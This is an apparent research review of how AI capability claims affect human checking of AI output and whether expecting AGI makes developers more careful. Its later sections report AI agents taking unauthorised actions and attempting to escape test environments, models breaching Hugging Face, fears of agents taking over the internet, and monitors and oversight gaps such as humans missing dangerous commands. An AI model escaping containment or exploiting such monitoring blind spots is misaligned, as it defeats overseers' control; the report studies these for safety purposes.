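The word "AI" may already raise expectations so much that further praise adds little. That would fit the placebo results but not the experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which the grander description had an effect even though both groups believed they were using an AI. An important difference between the tasks is that the students could defer to a system's judgement, whereas Kloft's participants had no AI output to accept or reject.

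### What people do when an AI seems sure

Some experiments have measured checking directly, but they varied how confident the AI's answers sounded, not how the system was described. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and everyone could consult other sources. For two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

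First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct answers from 64% to 73%. People who saw these hedges searched the internet more often after a hedged answer (34%) than after an unhedged one (23%). They were less keen to use the system, but they rated its trustworthiness at 3.86 out of 5, close to the 3.90 given by people who saw no hedges. Trust ratings alone would therefore not have shown the improvement.

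The same experiment shows why agreement with an AI is a poor measure of whether people checked it. People who never saw the AI's answers gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time. They got 74% of the questions right, more than the people who saw the AI's unhedged answers. Of those without the AI, 93% said they had used their own internet search on a typical question, compared with 19% of those with it. Some of that gap is harmless, because people with the AI could read the links in its answers instead. But they said they had relied on those links in 64% to 72% of cases, while the software recorded a click in only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles, and others may have overstated how much they used the links.

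*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on effort. The researchers paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw a link to a Google search and an estimate of the probability that the statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements really were true.

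People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. That figure overstates the effect of the AI, since statements on which the AI is confident may also be easier for people. The second stage dealt with this by randomly showing or withholding the AI's prediction. Seeing it cut the share of statements for which people said they used outside sources from 69% to 63%, and the share for which they clicked the Google link from 42% to 37%. Average time fell from 48 seconds to 45. The reductions were largest where the AI was confident:

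| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in use of outside sources | Change in time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −7.4 percentage points | −4.4 seconds |
| 25% to 75% | −2.9 percentage points | −1.0 seconds |
| Above 75% | −10.6 percentage points | −7.0 seconds |

People check an AI less when it seems sure. But they also gave its predictions too little weight. Whenever the AI's predicted probability was above about 69% or below about 33%, they would have been right more often if they had copied its prediction.

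Both results can hold because they concern different steps. A person first decides how much evidence to gather, then how to combine it with the AI's prediction. The participants gathered less evidence when the AI was confident, but were too sure of whatever evidence or hunch they had.

Suppose that half of all statements are true, and the AI gives one of them an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. After a quick search, the person has independent evidence that should count 3 to 1 in favour of "false". The correct odds are 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3 to 1, which is a 57% chance that the statement is true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people in effect raise the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6, where 1 would be correct for both. That gives odds of 4^0.8 × (1/3)^1.6, or about 0.5 to 1. The person puts the chance at 34% and overrules the AI after a shorter search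 than they would have made without it.

By the paper's estimates, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. The lost effort did little damage in this task, making people's own evidence noticeably worse only for statements that the AI rated as probably false. It may do more damage in other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people did better with a less precise AI.

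Less checking can also be the right response to a better system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o, correctly classified 86.4% of the statements by itself when it had internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if people responded to its predictions as they did to GPT-4o's, letting them make the final decision would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

The experiment cannot show whether a supplier's claims about a model would reduce checking as confident predictions do. Agarwal and colleagues presented every prediction as a number so that wording would not influence their results. Unlike a calibrated "95%" on one statement, the claim "our system has human-level intelligence" gives a reader no information about whether a particular output is correct. People might treat the two alike, but that is a guess.

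### Names of driver-assistance systems

Research on cars offers an older comparison, because a driver who takes their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road has stopped supervising the system. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. It named five systems that help with steering and speed but require the driver's full attention, without saying who made them. For "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist".

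Autopilot was already famous, so some drivers were probably responding to what they had heard about Tesla as well as to the name. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment by inventing two names for one system, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist". People who learned about AutonoDrive tended to expect more of it. However, their training stressed what the system could do, while the DriveAssist training stressed its limits, so the name was not the only difference between the groups.

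Both studies suggest that a name can change what people think is safe. But they measured opinions, and a driver who says it is safe to let go of the wheel may not let go on a real motorway.

### From individuals to organisations

None of these experiments used the term "AGI". The closest terms were "advanced" in the study by Chu and colleagues and "companion" in the one by Chen and colleagues, and they had different effects on reliance. "AGI" could have a stronger effect than either because it implies competence at everything, or a weaker one if people dismiss it as marketing or are alarmed by it and become more careful.

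The experiments are most informative about one person reviewing one output, so they bear mainly on one part of the inspection model, the chance that a check catches an error. Agarwal and colleagues measured a reduction in effort, which makes it plausible that describing an AI as highly capable would lower that chance. However, their participants were reacting to confident predictions, not to publicity.

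Employees also use a system for months, and experience may replace their first impression. Chen and colleagues found signs of this within a single session. People who had watched the companion video rated the cognitive abilities of language models at 5.4 out of 7 if they had already worked through the questions with Theta, compared with 5.8 if they had not. But experience corrects a belief only if people find out about errors, and a clerk who approves an AI's summary of a contract may never learn that it left something out. Even when Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every statement, the participants were still overconfident.

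Skilled staff may react differently from the students and online volunteers in these studies. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on radiologists, who judged their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI far too little weight. A bold claim about the AI's ability might lead such professionals to give it a more appropriate weight, if the system is accurate.

The experiments provide the least evidence about managers, who decide how many reviewers to hire and how long a trial should last. None of the studies had managers set a budget for checking. Managers often make these decisions before anyone in the firm has used the system, when much of what they know comes from the supplier's description. Chu's students were in a similar position when they read about their model, so first impressions could matter a good deal. But managers can also ask for test results, consult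 colleagues and take weeks to decide, and they answer to a regulator or an insurer if things go wrong.

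## What do organisations that deploy AI check, and do capability claims change it?

Workplace records cover the managers and long-term users missing from the laboratory experiments, but a drop in checking can have several causes at once. Staff may believe a claim about the system, be under orders to work faster, or be using a system that has improved enough to need less checking.

### Claims made without tests

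DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had neither tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The company's website displayed praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times, but FTC commissioner Ferguson pointed out that the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people.

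DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required it to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The FTC also barred it from claiming without evidence that it can replace any professional service.

The second company, Workado, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. An analysis in the Federal Register (2025) describes the claim as covering all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. Workado had not built the underlying model, which was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. The FTC alleged that the company never tested the tool on marketing copy and other plain writing, which its customers usually submitted. Independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, according to the FTC, while tossing a coin would average 50%.

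The detector may have worked well on academic abstracts, but Workado had not validated it on the text that customers needed it for.

Both cases rest on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. People who read a factual claim about a product's performance assume the seller has evidence for it, so making the claim without evidence is deceptive, and the FTC does not have to prove the claim false. In a letter about the DoNotPay case, the FTC (2025) described the violation as "unsubstantiated claims" that the service operated like a human lawyer. The FTC ordered Workado to stop advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". What counts as such evidence for an AI product is still unsettled, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about how the model was trained and tested (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's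 AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

The rule makes precise claims more expensive, since a seller who advertises 98% needs a test to support the figure. A vaguer claim, such as "we have reached AGI", may require no spending on tests. AGI has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say which test would support the claim, and a court might treat it as opinion. Sellers could respond to the rule by testing more or by making less specific claims.

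Neither case provides evidence that the claim caused the lack of testing. A small company may skip tests to save money and make bold claims to attract customers. But the cases show that a company can sell a system on its supposed abilities without measuring them, and that buyers may be wrong to treat an advertised figure as proof of testing.

### What workers say they check

In a survey published in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. A capability claim could produce this pattern by raising people's confidence in the AI, but a run of good results or an easy task could also produce it, and a correlation cannot distinguish between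 these explanations.

A much larger survey from the same year, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

Software developers provide the most detailed evidence, because AI now writes much of their code and reviewing each other's work was already part of the job. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). Sonar sells code-checking tools and recruited partly from its own user community, so its sample may be unusual. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a smaller survey, found even less thorough habits. Of its 116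 respondents, 25% read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately.

These answers are some evidence against the idea that people skip checks mainly because they believe grand claims about AI, since most of the people skipping them have doubts. But a developer who thinks that 98% of the code is right can say they do "not fully" trust it and still decide that checking isn't worth the time.

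Lack of time is at least as good an explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that AI agents produce. Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Of 239 surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers can review before it becomes part of the main code.)

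In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

Developers seem to check more when an error would do more harm, as the inspection model predicts. Half the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 63% required approval or a warning before an agent took a risky action. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they reviewed code for customers more strictly than internal or experimental code. Firms also limit where they use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The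 results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who use AI in their work have it write code in areas they know well, while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined records from more than 2,000 open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

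The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it probably came from a few prolific people rather than from reviewers trusting the AI more. One heavily automated group, which the paper calls "fleet operators", had less than 30% of its changes reviewed, but its rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. These contributors were already getting less review than others, for reasons unrelated to agents.

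### Trust earned through use

Trust based on use should grow gradually as people see results, while trust based on a claim should jump when the claim appears, before people have had time to test it. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allow a rough comparison.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving actions in advance with stepping in when something went wrong.

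The longest turns show a similar pattern. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases. A release brings both a more capable model and a burst of publicity, so a jump could have had either cause. The smooth growth means that neither the new models nor the claims made for them had a large immediate effect on how long people let the agent run.

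This is the best evidence that trust in AI at work comes mostly from use, but parts of it have other explanations. People who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the approval rate among those who remained. Some new users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Capability claims could also influence which firms adopt the product, which these figures don't measure.

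Real improvement clearly also played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people who seemed expert in the task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and that their sessions succeeded more often. So the people who delegated most were also the best placed to notice a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naivety drives delegation. However, an AI model rated the users' expertise, partly based on what they asked the agent to verify.

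People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one may not check them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The company also gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 89% of the same commands.

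At a catch rate of 13.6%, the break-even error rate in the inspection model's example would rise from 0.5% to 2.9%. The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they worked, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nobody had told them during the session that the agent had become more capable, so fatigue or habit explains the drop better than framing does.

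Adding human review to auto mode would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. The dangers that the software missed were therefore also harder for people to see, so a firm that assumed the two checks were independent would overestimate its protection.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and the testers' own code was not at risk. A developer with a live database at stake might read more closely. Still, the result weakens the assumption that requiring more approvals improves safety.

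In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. Many customers will have stopped approving actions one by one without forming any new belief about what the model can do, so statistics on human approval after that date partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

### An order to double output

Managers who expect a great deal from AI may demand more work from the staff who use it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer that were merged into the company's code.

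Average output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the order had little immediate effect. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. Comparing developers within the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

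Reviewing did not keep pace. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Most of the difference went to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentage of pull requests reviewed by people fell even though staff were checking more code, because the company was producing code faster than they could check it. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 at the end. People reviewed about 89 of the original 100 and about 210 of the 310. Reviews with comments rose from about 39 to 65, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew from 11 to about 100.

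The company's records do not support the common view that pressure to produce more always lowers quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Changes labelled as AI-written also received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size, so reviewers were not approving them unchecked just because a capable model had written them.

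He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Counting reversals leaves out defects that nobody has noticed, and fewer people were looking for them. Code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. The company also gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, and many of its projects were new, where the gains were largest. Under the same order, a firm with an old codebase and a tight budget might have fared worse.

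The share of changes that people reviewed seems to have fallen because the number of changes grew. It grew because developers really could produce more with AI, and management encouraged them to do so. How AI was described may have had an influence earlier, since an executive who orders staff to double their output with AI must already believe this is possible, and that belief could have come from experience, suppliers or the press. Developers showed little sign of responding to announcements. Anthropic released three new models during the study, two of which reviewers regarded as large advances, but developers who used AI did not gain detectably more than their colleagues after any release. These estimates are imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then.

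### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied less on human staff because of what it expected from AI, and later partly reversed this. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

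In December 2024 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, went far beyond those claims about one job and told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier, and its workforce had shrunk from about 4,500 to 3,500 as people left. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

Siemiatkowski changed his tone in May 2025, telling Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising customer service and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna started recruiting human agents again, beginning with a small trial of flexible remote work, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. It kept the assistant and its plan to employ fewer people overall. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

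As with OpenAI's delay to Astra, the public claim came too late to be the cause. Klarna stopped hiring around the end of 2023, before the assistant had completed its first month and long before Siemiatkowski's broad claim. What Klarna privately expected AI to do soon could have contributed, along with a wish to save money. Siemiatkowski blamed cost. The assistant's later growth suggests that it could handle many enquiries, and that Klarna's error was to generalise too far from this success.

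Klarna's early results might not have exposed that error. Suppose 95% of enquiries are routine and 5% are difficult, such as a disputed payment. If satisfaction with routine enquiries rises from 80% to 82% while satisfaction with difficult ones falls from 80% to 42%, the average stays at 80%. A manager who sees only the average has no reason to bring back human staff until the customers with difficult problems complain.

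## Does expecting AGI soon make a developer more careful or less?

A developer that expects AGI soon could hurry to beat its rivals, or slow down because a stronger system could do more damage. In race models, developers are more likely to hurry when the prize seems close, while in the inspection model they check more as the possible loss grows. There is evidence for both responses. OpenAI reportedly shortened its safety tests as its leaders grew more confident about AGI, while Anthropic delayed training a model because its chief executive thought AI was advancing too fast. Other things were also changing at both companies, so each case has other possible explanations.

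### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its most powerful models from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

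The reply is partly plausible. Software can run tests in an hour that would take people weeks, so a shorter period doesn't have to mean less testing. But automated tests look for problems someone has already thought of, and the tester's experience with GPT-4 suggests that some dangers emerge only when people explore a model for a long time. A fair comparison would need the hours of expert work and the number of tests behind each release, which OpenAI does not publish.

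Outside testers may now get more time than the o3 testers did. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two developers said that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was "more than two weeks". The survey's next option was "more than three weeks", so the longest access was probably between two and three weeks, still much less than six months.

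It is harder to say whether expecting AGI caused the cut. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that competed with OpenAI's best, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition for the rush. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that believes AGI is close has more to lose by coming second. But OpenAI would have had a reason to hurry even if it only wanted to sell more subscriptions. And in 2026, when its leaders were making even stronger claims about AGI, it delayed Astra's release to do more testing.

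### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI once used a forecast of very powerful AI to justify spending more on safety. In July 2023 it said that AI much more intelligent than people could arrive within the decade, and set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control it within four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team had never received close to 20%.

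The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, while the company's total compute kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and so promised the team 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be 0.5% of the total.

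The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on course if it counted the safety work of other teams. Outsiders could not check that claim, because the company never published an account of what it had delivered. The forecast clearly affected what OpenAI promised, but according to Leike and Fortune's sources, it had much less effect on what the safety team received, even though OpenAI made the promise publicly and put one of its founders in charge of the work.

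### What employees say

Some former OpenAI employees still think that developers are moving too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He said in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that AI cannot be scaled up safely and that the people doing it "are doing something wrong". Steven Adler called the companies' recent pauses in training a good first step in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

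In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) also covered a resignation from Anthropic and found researchers who thought the leading companies were too focused on racing.

People who resign over safety are likely to be more critical than those who stay, and neither Kokotajlo nor Adler took part in OpenAI's decisions in 2026. But Kokotajlo has recently given talks to developers' current employees, and he described their companies as having a continuous internal debate about whether to stop.

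That debate appears to have intensified. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others question whether to train them at all. Knowing more about the unreleased models than the public does has made these employees more cautious.

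But cautious employees who expect AGI soon may not make their company more careful. If the most worried of them resign, the company loses the people who would have argued for longer tests, and it could become less careful as a result. Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike all expected very powerful AI fairly soon, and all three left OpenAI within a few months of one another.

Commercial pressure also discourages caution. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. Investors will expect a return on that money, and a developer whose models fall behind will struggle to provide one.

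### Anthropic's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that faster progress was a reason to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

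The essay calls for "pacing", which means giving companies enough time to make each model safe without halting progress altogether. It proposes three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

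Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. The other steps, which make up most of the slowdown Amodei wants, depend on rivals and governments joining in.

Amodei had expected powerful AI for years without asking for a slowdown. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, said it could arrive as early as 2026. The essay on pacing says that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

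This counts against the simple idea that expecting AGI soon makes a developer careful. Amodei already expected AGI soon in 2024, but the evidence about existing models had changed by 2026. A critic could reply that the delay did harm, because Anthropic helped to speed up the race during the years when its chief executive saw no point in slowing it.

The evidence for faster progress is also difficult for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks the work AI does on AI research. Its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude gathered the evidence on how staff and AI did each task, and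 a separate copy of Claude judged how much of the task was automated.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Because of the redactions, the public can't see most of the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that AI is accelerating.

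### The six-week delay

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

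The company had also paused some model launches and started working with outside evaluators. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into better models. The delay addresses recursive self-improvement by stopping each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause. It argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over how others behave. Expecting powerful AI soon therefore gives Amodei reasons both to hurry and to take care. The essay resolves this conflict by recommending a slower pace that would still keep American companies ahead.

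Anthropic may have had other motives. It had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and Amodei writes that job candidates have chosen the company because of its safety practices, so a reputation for care can be good for business. But a new public company that holds back its next product risks disappointing investors, so the delay probably had a real cost.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused training earlier in the year after AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests. Nolan gives details of those pauses, as does Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

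| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company held back | Trial-and-error training of its newest models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Training of unreleased models | Pretraining of its next model |
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold in mid-August | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
| Stated reason | An incident, and test results for Astra | Two incidents | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

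The November delay is better evidence that expectations can make a developer careful, because there was no accident at the time to prompt it. But the incidents were only a few months old, and Amodei had cited one of them in September as a reason to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of the leading developers had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei also signed it. Without the incidents, the forecast might have led to a shorter delay or none.

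A company's statements about its pace can also change quickly. On August 19, Constantin reported Anthropic's view that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Nolan reported that Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks. Neither article gives the pause's start date, so Anthropic may have changed its mind in between, or may have meant only that it needed no further slowdown.

The incidents led to new safeguards. OpenAI built a monitoring system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all, so some of the extra effort began before the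 incidents of late July.

### Judging the delay by days gained

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, thinks the delay will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate.

A six-week delay in starting pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days, because its research continues in the meantime and pretraining can then use any better methods its researchers have found. The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it for every new model during the period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60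 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislation to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All of these estimates are medians from very wide distributions.

Days gained are a reasonable measure because Amodei's own argument is about time. If an extra year or two of research would make AI much safer, a delay of two or three days contributes very little. A company would need about 120 to 180 such delays to gain one year.

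Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. Its members and Amodei all expect very powerful AI soon, so that expectation can't explain why they recommend such different levels of caution. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether China would agree to slow down.

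The delay may have reduced risk even if dangerous abilities arrive no later than they would have without it. Anthropic wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment before training began, and six weeks of such work could prevent a theft. Outsiders would have to know what Anthropic's staff achieved in those weeks to judge whether the delay reduced risk.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between research into more capable AI, safety research and customers. The developer can increase safety research without changing when new capabilities arrive by giving customers less compute. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving customers' compute to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point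 of those from the best policy Gan tested that also cut capability research.

If Gan is right, a measure can greatly reduce risk without delaying dangerous capabilities at all. However, the size of the benefit depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, and no one has measured in practice the rate used in the model. The model also doesn't show that Anthropic's delay moved any compute to safety.

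The number of days gained is also a poor measure of how much Anthropic was willing to give up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. So the delay can be a real sacrifice for the company and still do little to postpone dangerous AI, particularly if other developers carry on as before.

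### The AI Safety Index

Individual cases can't show whether developers as a group are becoming more careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, tries to measure this by grading companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Staff collected public documents up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey, which five completed.

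Seven experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each graded the areas closest to their expertise and could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score. The area most relevant to AGI is "existential safety", which covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

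| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

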